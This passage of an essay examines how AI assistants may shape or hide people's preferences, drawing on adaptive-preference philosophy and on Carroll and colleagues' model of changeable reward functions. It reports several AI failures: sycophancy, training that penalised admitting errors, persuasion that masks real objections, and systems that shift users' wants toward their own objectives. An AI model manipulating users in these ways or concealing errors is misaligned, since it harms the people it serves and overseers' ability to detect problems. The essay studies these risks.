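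These cases are evidence against the idea that algorithms make people passive. But the drivers, clinicians and students all disliked something they could see, such as a low fare or hours at a screen, so we can learn little from their resistance about influence that people enjoy or don't notice. The number of errors people caught is also a poor guide to how many they missed.

The reaction to the withdrawal of GPT-4o is harder to interpret. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In Hirschman's terms, the protest was a successful use of voice. But these users were defending a model that had been the subject of a sycophancy scandal a few months earlier, although OpenAI had reversed the update that caused it.

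Some of the protest surely signaled an error. A novelist who had spent months learning to work with GPT-4o lost the tool without being consulted, and she could reasonably object even if the new model were better on average. The company had made one decision for everyone, and restoring the choice was a sensible correction.

Others may have protested because they were attached to the model. Sharma and colleagues studied 4,150 conversations in which Claude users showed moderate or severe signs of attachment. These users most often treated Claude as a therapist or a romantic partner. Some kept files to preserve its identity between conversations and worried about losing it. Stronger attachment was correlated with more signs that a risk of harm had become real, though this doesn't show that one caused the other.

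When users protest the loss of an AI model they are attached to, the protest is evidence that losing it hurt, but it doesn't settle whether the model was good for them. People grieve when a favorite café closes, and a smoker would also be upset if the shop stopped selling cigarettes. To find out, someone would have to ask the users what they used the model for and how they were doing some months after it was gone. A novelist might still miss a useful tool, while a lonely man might have started seeing friends again or might have nobody to talk to.

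### When refusal is a mistake

Treating refusal as a sign of error assumes that people usually have good reasons to refuse. Often they don't. Imagine that a doctor prescribes tablets for high blood pressure to 100 patients, and 30 stop taking them:

- 10 stop because the tablets make them dizzy.
- 12 stop because they feel well and wrongly assume that they no longer need treatment.
- 8 mean to take them but keep forgetting or putting it off.

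The pharmacy's records look the same for all 30 patients who stopped taking the tablets, so the doctor has to find out why each one stopped. If she treats every refusal as a sign that the prescription is wrong, she takes useful medicine away from 20 people, but if she puts every refusal down to ignorance or weakness, she keeps giving 10 people tablets that make them ill.

A persuasive AI makes it harder to detect errors from refusals. Suppose it calls all 30 patients who stopped taking their tablets and persuades 24 to start again. This benefits the patients it persuaded among the 20 who had no good reason to stop, and is perhaps the best case for personalized AI guidance. But if it was equally persuasive with the 10 whose tablets made them dizzy, 8 of the 24 are now taking tablets that make them dizzy. The doctor sees that refusals have fallen from 30 to 6 and cannot tell how much of the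 improvement is real.

Planners have also been too ready to blame refusal on ignorance. British officials in Malawi presumably thought that farmers who refused to build ridges didn't understand soil erosion, but the farmers were right. Even when the planner is right about the facts, refusal may reveal a flaw in the plan. A blood pressure tablet won't work if the patient keeps forgetting to take it, so he may need a different schedule. It is safer to treat refusal as a reason to investigate than as proof that either side is wrong.

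### Whether an AI could look for dissent

An AI could privately ask millions of people what they dislike and follow up on each answer, rather than wait for them to object. It could also raise possibilities that they think are out of reach, as Scott did when he asked about land reform. In the invented example, well-fitted influence left 180 of the 200 badly served people unaware of any problem. If careful questions helped a third of them recognize it, the planner would learn of 60 more errors. With the 10 existing signals, that makes 70, more than the clumsy plan produced.

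Sharma and colleagues have shown that AI can find harms that users didn't report and had even rated favorably. Anthropic has also let three outside research institutions design and run their own studies with the tool Sharma and colleagues used. Outside studies matter because a company that looks only for the errors it expects may miss others.

A developer could also test directly whether persuasion was hiding errors by giving everyone the same plan but leaving out the persuasion for 100 people chosen at random. In the invented example, about 6 of those 100 would object, compared with about 1 in 100 of the others. The gap would show how many objections the persuasion was preventing. Someone would still have to examine the cases, since some of the prevented objections may have been bad ones.

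AI could probably find dissent better than any official did. But its owner decides whether it looks, and may not want to pay to find bad news about a popular product. The training methods Williams and colleagues tested also worked against such a search, because admitting an error lowered the model's score.

People may not speak freely to an AI assistant either. In Sedaka, a laborer called Pak Yah would sit on his steps with other poor men who opposed the ruling party. Scott found that they talked differently there than they would have if Basir, the party's local strongman, had been present. He thinks dissent needs places where the powerful aren't listening, and notes that fear of spies alone can silence people. An assistant that someone uses all day could be present in most of those places. People might confide in it more readily than in an official, but they would be confiding in a system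 that a company controls.

Knowing about dissent doesn't guarantee a good response. The farmers could evade a tithe they thought unfair partly because officials didn't know how much rice they grew. An AI with data on every household's harvest could have explained the farmers' objections to the government, but it could also have given officials a list of people to prosecute.

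## Preferences shaped by deprivation or by the AI itself

Even an AI that asked everyone in private what was wrong with their lives would miss problems that people had stopped minding. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if someone formed it by adjusting to limited or bad options. *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) describes the standard case, in which people scale back their desires to match what is probable or at least possible.

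Suppose a woman called Meena left school at nine because her parents could only afford to educate her brothers. She is now thirty-five, runs a vegetable stall and reads slowly. A free evening class has opened nearby, but she tells her AI assistant that she has all the schooling she needs, and she seems content.

An assistant that defers to her will help with the stall and never mention the class, so her parents' decision will keep limiting her life. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) warns that an AI guided by people's preferences could act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination. An assistant that tries to change her mind avoids this, but it has to use a standard she didn't supply to judge that more schooling would be better for her, much as Nyerere thought that villagers would be better off with schools.

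Meena's case is harder than the smoker's because Meena's words and behavior agree. The smoker's words conflicted with her purchases, which gave a machine some reason to look further. Meena may also have made none of the errors that economists try to remove when they purify preferences.

### How the preference formed

The social theorist Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster argues that the fox's new preference is not autonomous, meaning that it isn't really the fox's own, because frustration changed what he wanted without his choosing or noticing it.

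People can also adjust their desires deliberately, which Elster calls character planning. A pianist who realizes that she will never play professionally may set out to enjoy playing for friends. She comes to value what she can have, instead of belittling what she can't have, as the fox does with the grapes. Elster also distinguishes adaptation from learning. Someone who has tried both city and country life and prefers the country will usually still prefer it after moving back to the city, but an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the options change.

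An AI following Elster would ask Meena how she came to feel as she does. If she once wanted to be a nurse and stopped thinking about it after her father said no, her contentment is suspect. If she thought hard about it and chose to take pride in her stall, the AI should leave the matter alone.

She would be describing events from twenty-six years ago, though, and her present feelings probably affect how she remembers them. Elster's account also gives an assistant a reason to doubt a preference without showing what the person would want if her history had been different. Some women who were free to study would still have preferred to run a stall.

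### Contentment as a measure of well-being

Sen and Nussbaum are less concerned with how a preference formed than with how badly off a contented person may be. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that adaptation is a problem for any view that equates well-being with happiness or satisfied desires, because a person can become satisfied by wanting less.

Sen often cites a survey by Indian health researchers in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 percent of widowers but only 2.5 percent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, although Sen had good reason to think that widows were generally more deprived. He later pointed out a similar pattern across Indian states. People in Kerala lived longest and were the most literate, yet they reported more illness than people in Bihar, where lives were much shorter.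 An AI that allocated help according to how much illness people reported would therefore favor Kerala over Bihar, even though Kerala was healthier.

The survey recorded what widows said about their health, not what they wanted. Some may have known they were ill and seen no point in saying so, like the villagers of Sedaka who thought protest was useless. But an AI that learns from what people tell it would be misled whether the widows didn't know they were ill or chose not to say so.

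An AI following Sen would consider how Meena feels and also what she can do, such as whether she can check a supplier's bill, read the label on her son's medicine or apply for a different job. If she can't, her satisfaction isn't enough to show that she is doing well. A doctor can check a widow's claim that she is well by examining her, but a reading test only shows how well Meena reads, and someone still has to decide how much that matters in her life. Sen has declined to fix a list of the capabilities that matter and leaves the choice to public discussion.

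Nussbaum lists ten capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought (which includes basic education); emotions; practical reason; affiliation with others; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She thinks governments should secure all ten for everyone up to a threshold, whether or not people ask for them.

Nussbaum wants people to be able to do these things, but adults may choose not to. Someone with enough food, for example, is free to fast. An AI following Nussbaum would tell Meena about the class and help her find a way to attend, but accept her decision if she still declined. It would press harder about her daughter's schooling, because Nussbaum thinks governments may require children to go to school so that they have real choices as adults.

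Nussbaum defends the list partly by arguing that people who have gained such capabilities rarely want to give them up. That is better evidence than Meena's opinion of a class she has never attended. But it isn't independent, because schooling affects how people judge schooling, as may have happened with Tanzanians who grew up in the new villages.

### Questioning a preference together

Khader (2011), in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, defines adaptive preferences more narrowly, as preferences that perpetuate the deprivation of the people who hold them. She calls her approach deliberative perfectionism. It is perfectionist because it relies on a view of what makes a human life go well, and deliberative because outsiders must work out with the people concerned whether a preference conflicts with their flourishing and what to do about it.

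According to a review of *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader thinks public institutions should intervene when women have "inappropriately adaptive preferences." She accepts that deprivation can distort people's values but denies that this takes away their claim to help design the programs that will affect them.

An AI following Khader would tell Meena that it thinks the class might be good for her, then ask what she thinks. She may explain that she sells most of her vegetables in the evening, or that her husband's family would mock her for studying. In that case she never wanted less schooling for its own sake, and a morning class or a group of women who attend together might help. She might also convince the AI that it has overrated schooling for someone with her plans.

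An aid worker who hears good objections from several women can change her mind and redesign the program. A commercial assistant may change its advice to Meena while its developer keeps the same standard for everyone else. Unless Meena's answers can affect that standard, the conversation is closer to persuasion than to the joint deliberation Khader wants.

### In defense of adjusting

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. Nearly everyone gives up some ambitions because they are out of reach, and people often live better for it. On his view, whether an adaptive preference is worth pursuing depends on the person's own appraisal of it.

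An AI following Bruckner would ask Meena to consider whether she approves of wanting so little schooling. If she does, it would help her with the stall. Critics object that someone who sets her aims extremely low to avoid disappointment wastes her life, but Bruckner resists the idea that her talents determine what she ought to want. He admits that the test needs more work, since people can reflect carefully and still endorse something irrational. But requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding.

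There is another reason to be careful about treating contentment as a symptom of deprivation. Outsiders may suspect that disabled people who say their lives are good have only adapted to hardship, but disabled people know far more about those lives than outsiders do. If an AI took their complaints as evidence of deprivation and their contentment as evidence of adaptation, nothing they said could correct it. British officials in Malawi could have used the same reasoning to dismiss whatever local people told them.

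### A model in which the AI changes the person

People also adapt to their assistants. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favors personalization but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts a user's wants toward its own objectives and then appears to serve those wants.

Russell's assistance game cannot represent this, because it treats the person's preferences as fixed. Russell is also a co-author of a model that lets them move. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call it a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It works like this:

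1. At each step, the world is in a state *s* and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects her judgments, including her preferences, beliefs and moods.
2. The AI takes an action.
3. The action can change both *s* and θ, with known probabilities.
4. Each θ has its own reward function, which scores every action the AI might take, including actions it takes when the person is in some other state.

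The last point is a problem because a person can score the same action differently in different states, and nothing in the model determines which score counts.

In one of the paper's examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. A nudge makes her energized by the next step. If the AI leaves her alone, she becomes or stays tired. Her two states score its actions as follows:

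| | AI leaves her alone | AI nudges her |
|---|---|---|
| Diana when tired | +10 | −100 |
| Diana when energized | −100 | +100 |

When she is energized, she wants the AI to nudge her even at times when she is tired and would object. Over three steps, starting with Diana tired, the totals depend on whose scores the AI uses:

| Preferences that judge each step | Never nudges | Always nudges | What the AI does |
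|---|---|---|---|
| Her initial ones | 30 | −300 | Leaves her alone |
| Her current ones at that step | 30 | 100 | Nudges her |
| Her final ones | 30 | 300 | Nudges her |

Most people would probably be glad if the AI got Diana exercising. But Carroll and colleagues give another example with exactly the same numbers, in which an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist he wants to see them all the time. So an objective can't reward the AI for nudging Diana without also rewarding it for converting Bob.

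The same numbers could describe Meena. She would rather not hear about the class, but if she started it, she might be grateful for every reminder. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether her case is like Diana's or Bob's.

### What each objective rewards

If an AI judges everything by a person's initial preferences, it has no incentive to help the person outgrow them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may keep encouraging those patterns after he would have begun to question them. Retraining the chatbot later doesn't necessarily help, because by then he may ask for the same encouragement.

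Following a person's initial preferences doesn't prevent an AI from influencing that person either. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI loyal to his original ambition encourages him to pursue it and then keeps him at it while he is miserable.

Using current preferences rewards the AI for making a person easier to please, even though it seems fairer to let her judge each moment as she lives it. In Diana's case, nudging for *H* steps scores −100 + 100(*H* − 1), while leaving her alone scores 10*H*, so nudging scores higher from the third step. Even a one-point advantage per step would eventually be enough. If the energized Diana scored each nudge at 11 instead of 100, nudging would score higher after 111 steps, or less than four months at one step a day. Carroll and colleagues prove a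 more general result for simple cases with one possible, irreversible change. If a person's average score after the change would be higher than the best she could get without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will change her.

Limiting how far ahead the AI plans reduces this incentive but creates others. An AI that considers only the next step will choose clickbait that people enjoy now, even if it makes them lose trust in the service later.

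An AI that optimizes for people's final preferences has the most freedom to influence them, because they judge the result only after the AI has influenced them. Carroll and colleagues think the usual chatbot training resembles this objective, since people rate an answer after reading it. They think this would help explain sycophancy.

More cautious objectives mostly lead the AI to do nothing. It would leave Diana alone if it were judged by the preferences she would have had without it, or if it were forbidden to change how her preferences would have developed.

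Carroll and colleagues' proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence if every version of the person considers it at least as good as having no AI. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that cannot be made better for one version without becoming worse for another. But the tired Diana scores any plan that includes a nudge below 30, so only inaction passes. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and conclude that each either risks undesirable influence or is impractically cautious.

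The examples are tiny, and the researchers assume they already know all of a person's possible preferences and how each action would change them. Their results show that these failures can happen, but not how often real assistants cause them. The researchers are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants are changing, even without a theory of which wants should count.

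### Telling good changes from bad ones

Work on personalization only partly addresses this problem. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) presents a method for learning individual users' preferences, and lists as a limitation its assumption that those preferences stay the same. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether an assistant notices that a user's preferences have changed, and marks an answer wrong if it follows the old preference. This scoring is sensible in the benchmark, where a specified life event causes every change. But in real use, a model trained to follow the latest preference would also follow a change that it had caused itself.

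*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when a person's moral preferences change, an AI should give her later decisions more weight if they reflect more thought, but ignore the change if her answers merely fluctuate. To tell the two apart, developers need to know what caused the change, which a record of her choices doesn't show.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build directly on Carroll and colleagues' model. They think ParetoUD would usually recommend inaction in practice, and that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences anyway. They propose letting an AI pursue a person's well-being only in ways that meet certain constraints. For example, it should not:

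- set her immediate wants against her longer-term commitments and values.
- leave her with a result that she rejects when she looks back.
- shift her preferences too far or too fast compared with some baseline.
- make her factual beliefs less accurate.

When it is unsure what she wants, it should also favor actions that keep her options open.

Whether an assistant exceeds the limit on influence depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose Meena's interest in studying is 2 on a ten-point scale and would stay there without an assistant. With one, it rises to 3, 4, 5 and 6 over four months. The monthly differences from having no assistant are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10 and exceed a limit of 6. But Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. If a good tutor would have raised her interest by the same amounts, the differences are all zero and the assistant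 is within the limit.

They acknowledge that no intervention is an inadequate baseline for judging an AI when people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. So before choosing a baseline, someone has to decide whether Meena's preference reflects either of these, which was the original question. Their framework makes that decision explicit, which is better than leaving it inside the training process, but it doesn't specify who should make it.

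### Widening a person's options first

An assistant can reduce the conflict by improving a person's options before deferring to her. It could help Meena find a class outside her busiest hours, get a cousin to watch the stall, and try two lessons without enrolling. If she still says no, her refusal is much better evidence of what she wants than it was when attending would have cost her a day's income.

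This probably works well for people who have ruled something out only because it was impractical, and it does little harm to those who really don't want it. It is less certain to change preferences that deprivation has shaped deeply. Philosophers have discussed poor women who still preferred a subordinate role after receiving microfinance loans that were supposed to empower them. One explanation is that the role earned them other people's recognition. Adding an option doesn't help a woman much if she would lose her neighbors' respect by choosing it.

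Widening someone's options also requires a judgment about which ones are worth having. The assistant arranged a reading class for Meena, but it could have found her a choir or a second stall instead. Because time and money are limited, each offer takes the place of another. According to LibreTexts, the capability approach sometimes comes down to satisfying people's desires, so adapted desires can affect it too. If Meena chooses which options the assistant works on, she may choose only those she already thinks suitable for a woman like her.

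### Asking for endorsement after reflection

Another possibility is to ask people whether they endorse their preferences after time to reflect. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues, following Sen, that introspection and discussion can reveal what behavior does not, such as second-order desires (desires about what to desire). *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly distinguishes satisfying a preference induced by an AI from fulfilling a commitment that is informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision.

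Endorsement can fail to separate good influence from bad. Suppose an assistant persuades 100 women like Meena to take the class, and a year later 85 of them are glad they did. A different assistant persuades another 100 to ignore it, and 85 of those are also glad. The numbers are invented, but people do tend to accept the lives they have. Both assistants could report an 85 percent success rate, even though they gave opposite advice. Kanwal and Tran's test of whether Meena rejects the result has the same weakness, since they apply it to the preferences she has at the end.

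The wording of a question can also affect the preferences people state. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers reworded a question to bring people's stated preferences closer to the formula a machine used to interpret them. One rewording helped the machine learn what the researchers intended, while another had no consistent benefit. The researchers wanted accurate answers, but a company could use the same technique to get answers that suit its own interests.

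The test would be more informative if someone outside the company asked the questions and sought out women who have lived both ways, such as those who left the class after six months. Meena could also write down beforehand what would make her regret the class, so that her later answer isn't the only evidence.

Even then, someone has to decide which reflection counts. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She may have sincerely meant both requests and thought about both. If the assistant follows the later request, it assumes that people's judgment improves with time, or at least that their current wishes take priority over their earlier plans. If it holds her to the first request, it assumes that she was wiser when she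 made it.

### Applying a minimal list of goods

A short list like Nussbaum's allows an AI to question someone's preferences only when they lack something basic. An assistant using it would have a reason to mention the reading class to Meena, but no reason to pressure a contented stallholder who reads well into taking a degree.

Using the list means assuming that its items are good for everyone, including people who deny it. Someone has to set the thresholds. Meena reads slowly, and whether she falls below the threshold depends on whether the standard is reading a price label or a rental contract. The items can also conflict. If studying means she sees less of her children, she gives up some affiliation for education, and the list alone can't determine whether that is worth it. Still, people can read the ten items and argue about them, which they cannot easily do with a preference for self-expression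 that training has left in a model.

Much also depends on what an AI does when it finds that someone lacks one of the goods. As with Sunstein's choice engines, unwanted advice does Meena little harm, while never hearing of the free class could be a great loss if she would have loved it. This difference justifies telling her about the class, and perhaps asking again when her circumstances change. It is a much weaker argument for months of skilled persuasion, which could bring women into the class whether or not it suited them.

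A minimal list gives less protection against changes that the AI itself causes. Over several years, an assistant might lead Meena to care more about expanding her business and less about her sister. She would still be healthy, literate and well fed, which puts her above every threshold, and she might sincerely say that she was happier. Someone who objected would need to hold a fuller view of a good life than the list contains, or to argue that she was entitled to form her priorities without that much help.
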